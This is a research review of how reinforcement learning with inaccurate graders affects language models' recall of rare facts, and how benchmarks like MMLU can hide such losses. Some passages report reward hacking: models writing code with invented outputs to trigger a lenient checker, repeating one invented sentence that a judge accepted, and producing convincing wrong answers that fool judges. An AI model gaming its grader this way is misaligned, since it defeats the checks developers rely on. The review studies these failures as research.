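Across all six combinations of model and dataset, models trained on their own vote scored an average of 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key. The gap was small because training mostly taught the models to recognise their own uncertainty. Even a model trained on the answer key chose which questions to answer no better than the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers and abstaining where they disagreed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that hiding low-confidence answers after a model had produced them worked as well as training it to abstain.

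The model's own vote failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on this dataset. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded more wrong answers than right ones in that range. The trained model abstained on only 12% of new questions and answered 28% wrongly. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed the problem, but developers would need some labelled questions to find out that the threshold should be higher, and even 100 gave only a very rough estimate of where to set it.

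*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes a run in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Over about 260 steps, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the reward itself kept rising. Yue and Vance took the majority vote once, before training, and stopped after 120 steps, which may be why none of their 18 main own-vote runs collapsed.

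### Runs that did lose answers

The model could still recall the capitals it refused to give, but this was not true of every refusal in these experiments. The answer key for Natural Questions lists short strings, and grading against it marked 37–39% of right answers wrong, compared with 4–13% on the other two datasets. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of Qwen's six runs collapsed.

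When Yue and Vance forced those four collapsed models to answer, the models got 4.4% of new questions right, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model. Nearly half of the attempts produced no answer. In the remaining runs with well-informed graders, forced accuracy stayed within half a point of the untrained model's on average. Training with the strict Qwen judge lowered it by 1.8 points. Yue and Vance left collapsed runs out of most comparisons between graders, which makes the answer key look safer. Including those runs raises the answer key's average loss of forced accuracy from 0.15 to 2.2 points.

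### How far the result reaches to rare entities

Yue and Vance drew their PopQA training questions from the best-known entities in the dataset, such as the Ottoman Empire. The median popularity score was 63,633 and the lowest was 24,568. The main result is therefore about a kind of question that the judges graded inaccurately, not about rare entities.

Two of their tests come closer. The 2,569 fresh questions, which produced the result on country questions, had a median popularity of 683. An earlier test used capitals of present-day places, most of them little known, with a median popularity of 1,345. These are the shares of known answers that the models refused there:

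| Grader | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1% | 11% |
| Model's own vote | 27% | 44% |
| Random rejections, matched for abstention | 17% | 63% |
| Strict Qwen judge | 61% | 80% |

Training on famous subjects can make a model lose answers about much less famous ones. For Llama, most of the loss also occurred with random rejections, which suggests that a strict reward made it refuse questions when it was less confident. A classifier that used only the untrained model's internal state, with no information about the judge, was good at predicting which new questions the trained model would refuse. Rare entities are especially vulnerable because models tend to be less confident about them.

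Grading by a vote among the model's own samples is unlikely to avoid the problem. If the model gives the right birthplace of a minor poet in three of 32 samples, that answer will never be rewarded. Training will then favour abstaining over giving the low-probability answers that Yang and colleagues moved into first place.

None of these tests isolates the effect of popularity, because the less popular questions also differed from the training questions in other ways. Yue and Vance ran some graders whose rejections depended on popularity, but they don't report those results separately.

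The experiments also covered only small models and answers of a few words. Rejections spread less in three even smaller models. Both lost categories come from PopQA-style questions, and most comparisons rest on two to six runs. The researchers tried to extend the test to open-ended requests but trained no models on them, because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category. The paper is a preprint, and no other group seems to have replicated it yet.

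### What lenient graders taught

The lost categories do not support the confabulation view, because the models refused to answer instead of making answers up. The lenient judges test that view better. After training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, Qwen gave wrong answers to 31% of new PopQA questions and Llama to 18%, compared with 10% and 11% after training with the answer key. But both models' overall scores stayed close to where they started. Training with the lenient judge mainly failed to teach the models to abstain, and they kept making the mistakes they would have made anyway.

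The KL penalty may have prevented worse losses. Yue and Vance trained a few models without it, and these abstained on fewer than 2% of TriviaQA questions. In two Llama runs with the lenient Qwen judge, accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%, so most of the answers were false. Llama lost only 2.8 points without the penalty when the grader was an answer key that also accepted 35% of wrong answers, which suggests that the judge's particular mistakes caused the larger drop. However, two Qwen runs with the same lenient judge improved slightly. A smaller Granite model, also trained without the penalty, answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. These few runs are the paper's best evidence for the confabulation view. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting, but they did not train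 against a lenient judge.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that false acceptances do the most harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums with decimals and added deliberate mistakes to an accurate checker. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models began writing code with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Rejecting right answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the models switched to another format. False rejections probably did lasting damage in Yue and Vance's experiments because the models could not change the question and could always get half a point by abstaining.

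A grader's mistakes seem to matter less when the model can't learn to trigger them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tests that wrongly accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these mistakes inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on held-out tasks. Similarly, wrongly rewarded answers in Yue and Vance's runs did not spread to other questions.

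*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also supports the confabulation view. It argues that a reference-free judge scores how plausible an answer is, and reports that models trained on such judgements learned to produce convincing wrong answers. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them. Yue and Vance's figures are compatible with this. Wrong answers that all their judges tended to accept carried over to new questions about three times as much as those that mainly one judge accepted. When a subject is obscure, every judge has little except plausibility to go on, so shared mistakes may be especially common there.

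## Whether a missing answer is forgotten, hard to reach or withheld

When a model stops giving the right birthplace for a minor poet, the fact may be forgotten, hard to reach or withheld. If it is forgotten, the weights no longer hold enough information to produce or recognise the answer. If it is hard to reach, the weights still hold it but the model seldom produces it when asked. If it is withheld, the model outputs "I don't know" but would give the right town if it had to name one. Developers would have to teach a forgotten fact again. They could bring back a hard-to-reach fact with better prompts or training in recall, and a withheld one by changing the reward for abstaining.

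A drop in accuracy does not show whether the missing answers are forgotten, hard to reach or withheld. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions about rare entities correctly before training and 20 afterwards. The model may no longer store the ten lost answers in its weights, it may still store them but give wrong answers a higher probability, or it may reply "I don't know" instead. It may also still give some of them in wording that the grader rejects.

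### Repeated sampling

The simplest test is to ask the same question many times and count the right answers. If the right answer appears in 10 of 100 samples, the model can still produce it, even if its most probable answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues' untrained models nearly matched the trained ones this way when given 256 attempts.

A count of zero proves much less, because after n wrong samples the true probability of a right answer could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For example, 128 failures only rule out probabilities above roughly 2.3%. Yang and colleagues excluded training questions with one or two right samples from their comparison of easy and hard questions, because so few are difficult to tell from noise.

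A right answer among many samples can also be a lucky guess. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The models' most probable answers were right 21% of the time, and the 1,000 samples included a right answer for 44% of the questions. But when the researchers used the model's internal signals to choose one of the samples, they got only 24% right. They suggest that the model may have guessed some of the right answers that this method missed.

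### Recognition among options

A model that cannot produce an answer may still pick it from a list. Calderon and colleagues tested this with questions that reverse the order of the source text. If an article says a band played its first concert at a certain club, the reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. But with four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models evidently recognised some answers they could not recall.

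A right choice does not prove that the fact is stored in the model. Calderon and colleagues matched the wrong options to the right one by type and theme, shuffled them, and asked each question eight times. A model that guessed at random each time would have only about a 3% chance of picking the right option at least five times. But repetition doesn't expose a guess based on clues in the question. A model with no information about a poet could choose Kraków all eight times because her surname looks Polish and the other towns are in Spain.

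### Forced answers and easier prompts

To test whether a model is withholding an answer, researchers can prevent it from abstaining, as Yue and Vance did when they recovered the refused capitals. If the model then gives the right answer about as often as it did before training, it was withholding it. If not, the fact may be forgotten or merely hard to reach. Forcing an answer also turns abstentions into guesses, so a fair comparison requires forcing the starting model to answer too.

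Easier prompts can help distinguish forgotten facts from those that are hard to reach. Besides supplying the passage that leads up to a fact, Calderon and colleagues tried letting models reason before answering. In models designed to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that they did not seem to have stored. For Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth. Much of the knowledge about rarer entities that this model seems to lack is therefore hard to reach.

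Calderon and colleagues' definitions make the recall problem look larger, though. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions about it. If success on each question were independent, per-question success rates of 96% on popular facts and 89% on rare ones would produce roughly the reported recall rates of 84.6% and 63.3%. Answers about the same fact are surely related, so the typical gap between popular and rare facts on a single question is probably between 7 and 21 points.

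### Probes of internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to judge from these activations whether a proposed answer was right. They then scored each question by

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

They calculated K from the probe's scores and from three scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to generate the answer or to call it true. The probe gave a higher K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the K from the best output score, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

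When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 0.761 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Its 1,000 samples included "Volvo", which the researchers also counted as right, but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For about 9% of all questions, no sampled answer was right, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

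When the list is short, the right answer can rank first by luck. With five wrong answers, a random ranking puts it first one time in six. A bias towards answers the model finds probable would have worked against this result, because the model had never sampled the answers in question. The probe shows only that the activations contain information that separates right from wrong answers, not that the model can use this information or that further training would lead it to give the answer. A failed probe is weak evidence of forgetting, since the information may exist in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Gekhman and colleagues do not break their results down by popularity.

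### Answers lost after supervised fine-tuning

Several studies have applied some of these diagnostics to facts that models lost in supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Knowing but Not Saying*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose target answers included an explanation. They then tested its general knowledge, grading answers by exact match. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, and on PopQA's rarer entities from 19.3% to 11.6%.

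To find out whether the model had lost TriviaQA facts, the researchers tested the same facts as open questions and as multiple-choice questions. After training, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the open questions but hardly changed on the multiple-choice ones. The researchers also read the model's answers to 300 questions that it had got right before training and wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the problem was the answer's format or length, such as a correct name followed by an unwanted explanation. When shown four worked examples, the model got 90.0% of the 300 right again. It had therefore neither forgotten nor withheld most of these answers, although some of its responses were plainly wrong.

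The result may be less reassuring for rare entities, because all 300 answers came from TriviaQA. *Knowing but Not Saying* also reports F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If a model adds unwanted words to right answers, F1 should fall less than exact-match accuracy. On TriviaQA it did, with F1 falling by 14.5 points and exact-match accuracy by 21.1. On PopQA, both fell by about 7.7 points, which suggests a larger share of the losses there were real errors.

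Learning new facts can do more damage than learning a new format. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues reported that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and, once they have learned them, make more mistakes about facts they already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt this experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered. A fact was "highly known" if the model was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right with only some prompts, "weakly known" if the correct answer was never its first choice but sometimes appeared, and "unknown" if it never produced the answer.

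The researchers then trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on facts outside the training set. They compared this with training on highly known facts alone, and with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from its own earlier output probabilities. These are the approximate shares of right answers:

| Facts in the test | Before training | After mixed training | After mixed training with self-distillation | After training on highly known facts only |
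|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Maybe known | 64% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| Weakly known | 15–17% | 14% | 13% | 4–5% |

Training on new facts reduced recall of "maybe known" facts more than recall of highly known ones, by 21 points against 13, and two larger models showed the same pattern. More surprisingly, training only on securely known facts removed most of the model's recall of weakly known ones (bottom row). Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training favours a way of answering that suits well-established facts. The weakly known group contained fewer than 200 facts, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that developers who train only on famous subjects, hoping to improve recall of obscure ones too, could make it worse.

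Kaplan and colleagues call these losses forgetting, but they measured only whether the model produced the right answer, and they acknowledge that some of the facts may still be in the weights. Their explanation also points towards facts that are hard to reach. In their simplified account, learning a fact about a new entity changes the score of a possible answer about an old one by

η · (answer term) · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

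where η is the learning rate, the answer term depends on how the possible answer relates to the newly learned one, and the product in angle brackets measures how similarly the model represents the two entities. The model gets the old fact wrong once a rival answer overtakes the right one. Facts with a narrow lead, which probably include many about rare entities, should therefore go first.

To test this explanation, the researchers taught the model facts about invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak after a million facts about names that resemble real cities, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 points after a million facts about random identifiers. So the number of new facts alone does not explain the loss.

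Popularity might also affect which facts a model can still recall after training, but the only direct test was too small to show whether it does. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match biological terms to their codes in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue. Before training, the model knew the codes for 43 of the 800 terms. During 20 passes through the training data, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. Terms in the training set were about 90% less likely to be lost at any given point than terms outside it.

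No other factor, including how often the term or its code appeared in medical articles, predicted the losses. But the estimates are very imprecise. The estimated risk of loss was a third as high for codes that appeared more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with popularity giving strong protection or none. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded only the model's most probable answer, so the 24 codes may have become hard to reach without being forgotten.

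Sampling was better at predicting gains. Of 379 terms that the model got wrong at first and never saw in training, it got 22 right at some point. At any given point, it was about 14 times as likely to get a term right if the term's code had appeared at least once in 50 samples before training. A seven-digit code is very hard to guess, so one right sample is better evidence of stored knowledge here than it would be for a poet's nationality.

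### How far this applies to reinforcement learning

The diagnostics work however a model was trained, but the proportions of forgotten, hard-to-reach and withheld facts probably do not carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning promotes only answers that the model already samples, so with an accurate grader it should cause less of the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. An inaccurate grader could bring the interference back by rewarding invented facts about people and places whose names resemble real ones. None of these studies tested this prediction.

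Reinforcement learning may also cause a smaller loss of weakly known facts than supervised fine-tuning does. With GRPO, a question that the model always answers correctly gives no training signal, so highly known facts would have little influence on the weights. Supervised fine-tuning keeps training on such facts.

Withholding, however, is probably more common after reinforcement learning than in the three fine-tuning studies. None of those studies trained a model to say "I don't know", whereas many reward schemes that developers use against confabulation give credit for it. A forced-answer test is therefore more important after reinforcement learning than these studies suggest.

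*Knowing but Not Saying* tested a remedy that might transfer. The usual KL penalty covers only the training questions, but the researchers applied a similar penalty to general text, after removing passages that mentioned the test answers. This prevented nearly half of Llama's accuracy loss on PopQA, leaving accuracy at 15.2% instead of 11.6%. Ordinary training on the same text increased the loss, leaving accuracy at 3.4%.

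Improvements are ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues point out that when reinforcement learning on factual questions raises a model's score, this may be because the model can better recall what it already knew or because training exposed it to related data.

### A worked example

Suppose a model correctly names an obscure poet's birthplace in 12 of 100 samples before reinforcement learning and in 2 of 100 afterwards. If the underlying probability had not changed, a fall this large would happen about once in 200 tries. That is good evidence of a real change if the fact was chosen in advance, but someone who searched 1,000 unchanged facts with similar success rates would expect to find about five such falls.

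The other answers give the first clue. Each row below is a possible set of 100 samples:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when it named a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 84 | 4 | 12.5% |
| After training, case A | 2 | 14 | 84 | 12.5% |
| After training, case B | 2 | 94 | 4 | 2.1% |

In case A, the model names a town less often but is right just as often when it does, so it is probably withholding the answer. In case B, abstention cannot explain the loss, and the fact is either forgotten or harder to reach. Further tests could narrow this down, but each result has more than one reading:

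| Test after training | Result | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more samples | About 20 right | The fact is hard to reach, or the model is guessing among likely towns |
| 1,000 more samples | None right | The fact is forgotten, or its probability is below about 0.3% |
| 100 forced answers | About 12 right | The model was withholding the answer |
| 100 forced answers | About 2 right | The fact is forgotten or hard to reach |
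| Four options, shuffled eight times | Right all eight times | The model recognises the town, or infers it from the poet's name |
| Four options, shuffled eight times | Right twice | The model has forgotten the fact, or the options mislead it |
| Probe of activations | Right town ranked first | The activations still favour it, or the ranking was lucky |
| Probe of activations | Right town ranked low | The fact is forgotten, or the probe cannot read it |

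Asking the same question about invented poets with similar surnames can rule out some of the guesses. If the model names the same town for 2% of them, then 2 right answers in 100 about the real poet are no evidence that it remembers the town. Running this control on the model before training shows whether the original 12 right answers reflected knowledge. The probe should also be tested on facts that the trained model still answers correctly, because training may have changed the activations so much that a probe built for the starting model no longer works.

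If every test fails, forgetting is the most likely explanation, but it is still only inferred from failed tests. Teaching the model the fact again could provide more evidence. In a separate experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, the model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn medical codes that had appeared in its samples before training, and 11.4 to learn codes that had not. If the model relearns the poet's birthplace much faster than it learns the birthplaces of comparable poets it never knew, some trace of the fact probably survived.

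## What an MMLU-style average can and cannot show

Developers have good reasons to track a model's knowledge with one average score on a test like MMLU. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, so developers don't need human annotators or a language-model judge. The saving matters because evaluation can use a lot of computing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that it took 10–20% of their computing budget while they worked out how to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The score also varies little between runs. When they ran 14 models three times each, the standard deviation of a model's MMLU score averaged 0.22 points.

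An MMLU-style average reliably shows large, general losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, scored about 25 points lower than its starting model over 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A loss confined to rare entities is much harder to see, because it affects few of the questions and may not change the model's choice even on those.

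### What MMLU asks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces MMLU, a benchmark designed to test what a model learns in pre-training. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-text answers are hard to grade and have no standard measure.

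In the original MMLU procedure, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Many developers now let the model reason first and then read the letter from its response. Random guessing scores 25%, and untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Ettinger and colleagues measured 90.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B, so strong models have little room to improve.

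Many of the questions require the model to apply knowledge to a new case. In one law question, a salesman ignores a sign, drives up to another man's house and is injured by a buried explosive, and the model must decide whether he can recover damages. Both men are invented, so the model has no facts about them to recall. In a medical question, the model must identify which damaged blood vessel would explain a patient's blood tests after a thyroid operation. These questions require knowledge of legal doctrine and anatomy that textbooks repeat many times.

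There seems to be no published count of how many MMLU questions concern rare entities. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the questions by subject and difficulty, not by how well known the people and places in them are. The "long tail of subjects" they mention refers to fields such as marketing and accounting rather than to obscure entities. Some questions on history, religion or miscellaneous facts may involve obscure names, but the share is probably small because exams mostly test what students are expected to have learned.

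Hendrycks and colleagues intended MMLU to reveal a model's blind spots as well as its average accuracy. They showed that GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Subject scores are less helpful for rare entities, which may be scattered across many subjects. They are also noisier than the average, since a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

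### How the loss shrinks

An example with invented numbers shows how small the effect on the average could be. Suppose a test about the size of MMLU has 14,000 four-option questions, and a model answers 85% correctly. Suppose also that 2% of the questions, or 280, are about rare entities, and that training reduces the share of these that the model knows from 40% to 20%.

The model guesses when it doesn't know, and is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy on the 280 questions is therefore 40% + 60%/4 = 55% before training and 20% + 80%/4 = 40% afterwards. Guessing has reduced a 20-point loss of knowledge to a 15-point loss of accuracy. In general, the fall in the average is

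fall = s · d · (1 − 1/k),

where s is the share of questions about rare entities, d is the loss of knowledge on them, and k is the number of options. Here it is 0.02 × 20 × 0.75 = 0.3 points, or 42 questions.

The standard error of a single score, which measures how much it depends on the particular questions chosen, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 14,000), or about 0.3 points. The fall is therefore no larger than the ordinary uncertainty in one score. The table compares it with what other tests would show if the model suffered the same loss. The errors are for the difference between two scores, treated as independent. (Comparing answers to the same questions before and after training would usually reduce them.)

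| Illustrative test | Fall in score | Standard error of the difference | Fall divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14,000 multiple-choice questions | 0.3 points | 0.43 points | 0.7 |
| Only the 280 questions about rare entities | 15 points | 4.2 points | 3.6 |
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions about rare entities | 15 points | 2.2 points | 6.8 |
| 1,000 open questions about rare entities | 20 points | 2.0 points | 10 |

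In this example, the loss goes undetected mainly because the benchmark averages the 280 questions about rare entities with 13,720 others. Scoring those 280 separately would reveal it. Nearly 6% of the questions would have to concern rare entities for the overall fall to reach twice its standard error. Even if the model had known all 280 answers and forgotten every one, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

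The multiple-choice format can hide more of the loss than these figures show, because they count every answer that a model can't recall as a guess. The model may instead recognise the answer among the options, as Calderon and colleagues' models evidently did with some answers. Suppose the model in the example still recognises three-quarters of the answers it can no longer recall. Then it has to guess for only 5 of the 20 points, and the average falls by less than 0.1 points. Clues that rule out some options would reduce the fall further.

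MMLU's original procedure would also miss answers that a model withholds. The scoring program always takes the most probable of the four letters, which forces the model to answer, so Yue and Vance's Llama model would probably score well on questions about the former capitals that it refuses to name for users. A model that writes out its response can instead decline and lose the mark, so the same loss may show up in one developer's MMLU score but not in another's.

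The average also does not measure confabulation, because a wrong choice lowers the score by the same amount whether the model was certain or guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues measured confidence separately and found that GPT-3's average confidence could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

### Gains that cancel losses

Gains on other questions can cancel out even a loss large enough to show in the average. In the example, 42 more correct answers among the other 13,720 questions would be enough. Training that improves the model's mathematics or its ability to follow the answer format could easily produce them.

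Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so instead of comparing averages, they record whether the model answered each question correctly before and after training. They call the share of questions that changed from right to wrong forgetting (F), and the share that changed from wrong to right backward transfer (B). The average changes by B − F, so it can stay the same even when both shares are large.

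Some of these changes are luck. A model may guess correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. They then subtract from both F and B an estimate of the share of changes due to chance:

C = (1 − a) · (1 − b) / (k − 1),

where a is accuracy before training, b is accuracy afterwards, and k is the number of options. If a corrected share would be negative, they set it to zero. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, F is 10 points and C is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 points. The corrected loss is then 8 points, though the paper gives about 6 for this example.

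The correction may also be too small. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and knows exactly the same answers before and after training. The correction assumes that the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, which means about 6.7% of its answers are lucky guesses. If it guesses again on those questions after training, three-quarters of the new guesses will be wrong on average, so F will be 5 points although the model has forgotten nothing. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, because it uses the error rate for all questions instead of the much higher error rate for guesses. However, real models often choose the same wrong option again instead of guessing purely at random, which makes chance changes less common.

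Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, on tests that included MMLU and 11 other public multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows some of the corrected totals. The correction subtracts the same amount from F and B, so their difference still approximates the change in average accuracy.

| Trained model | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in average |
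|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 9.3% | 15.4% | +6.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning training with reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 10.3% | +4.9 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Post-training with GRPO | 21.4% | 6.7% | −14.7 |

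Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, changed the average by less than a point, but the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on more than a fifth of the questions. The balance of gains and losses varied by area. In mathematics, 19.3% of questions changed from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong. In a group called Culture, 3.9% changed from wrong to right and 25.3% from right to wrong.

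An average can rise while one area declines. QwQ-32B's overall accuracy improved by about 5 points, but in the Culture group it lost 15.7% of the questions and gained 2.9%. A developer who saw only the average would have concluded that the training was harmless.

However, these losses are not evidence about rare entities, because a drop in the Culture or Knowledge group could come from something other than recall. The Culture group contains only two tasks, one on understanding sports and one on recommending films. The Knowledge group combines MMLU's miscellaneous and global facts subjects with a reading-comprehension test and a task about counting objects.

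Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. Harmon and colleagues attribute most of the losses in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to this, and report that the model sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained for coding sometimes put their answers inside program code. The researchers also showed worked examples to base models but not to instruction-tuned ones, so some of the changes between them may come from the prompt. They acknowledge that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to elicit it.

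INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the noise that remains after correction. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed the model, yet 1.3% of questions still went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. Less accurate models probably guess more often, so their results may be noisier.

Harmon and colleagues' study provides little evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They pooled the two methods in their analysis of reasoning models because they saw similar patterns with both. The released models they studied also differed in training data, developer and starting point, so the direct comparisons by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are better evidence.

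### MMLU and PopQA at each stage of training

A more direct check is to compare MMLU scores with scores on a recall test such as PopQA during training. Two projects at the Allen Institute for AI published both scores after each stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and Ettinger and colleagues trained their Olmo 3 models from scratch. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL).

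| Model | MMLU: SFT → DPO → RL | PopQA: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (same run, longer RL) | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 30.9 |

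PopQA and MMLU scores diverge most in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, its PopQA score had fallen by 5.1 points and its MMLU score had risen by 0.2. After 2,300 steps, MMLU was up 1.2 points from the start and PopQA was down 6.1, equivalent to losing one in six of the model's correct PopQA answers. The number of individual answers lost may be higher, because the PopQA score is also an average and gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

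Ettinger and colleagues describe consistent gains across all three stages, and most of their other scores did improve. Between steps 750 and 2,300, for example, the model gained 20 points on a test of following precise instructions. The training rewarded mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, so recall of obscure facts was not a main target.

Random variation in the model's answers cannot explain the fall, because PopQA scores varied by only 0.16 points on average between repeated evaluation runs. But each model comes from a single reinforcement-learning run, so it is unclear whether another training run would produce the same loss. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a similar recipe, lost only 1 point on PopQA during this stage.

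The scoring offers another possible explanation. Ettinger and colleagues checked PopQA answers with a method they call "EM Recall", which appears to accept a response if the right answer occurs somewhere in it. A longer response that mentions several candidates would then have a better chance of being accepted. DPO raised PopQA by 3.9 points in both models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. If DPO made the final responses longer and reinforcement learning made them shorter, the score could rise and fall without any change in what the model can recall. (Their list of settings labels PopQA as multiple choice. This is probably a slip, since one model scored 12.8%, about half of what guessing among four options would give.)

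The PopQA score could also have fallen because the model declined to answer more often. Its score on a set of safety tests rose during reinforcement learning, which could reflect more refusals in general. But the timing doesn't fit well, because most of the safety gain came after step 750, when the PopQA score fell by only one more point. Ettinger and colleagues released the models from each stage, so other researchers could test whether the missing answers are forgotten, hard to retrieve or withheld.

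In the Tülu models, by contrast, reinforcement learning changed PopQA scores by at most 0.2 points at any model size. Lambert and colleagues rewarded the models only for results that a program could verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or compliance with a formatting instruction. Their results show that reinforcement learning on other tasks need not reduce factual recall. The results don't show what happens when a narrow reward model grades factual answers, because this stage didn't use one.

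PopQA recall fell by 2.3 points during DPO in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, while MMLU rose by 4.4. DPO had almost no effect on PopQA in the other two Tülu sizes. Whether the Olmo models lost recall also depends on the starting point for the comparison. Compared with the supervised stage, the final 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 points higher on PopQA and the final 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points lower.

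MMLU and PopQA moved in opposite directions in eight of the table's 11 changes from one stage to the next, counting the longer Olmo run as a separate step. Several of these changes are only a few tenths of a point, so they don't show that improving one score harms the other. But a developer could not have used MMLU to tell whether PopQA was rising or falling.

### Models of similar size

The same disagreement appears between finished models. Lambert and colleagues compared several models that different developers post-trained from Llama 3.1. These models share their pre-training, so differences between models of the same size should come from later training or from how each model responds to the test.

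| Size | Post-trained model | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 71.2 | 20.2 |
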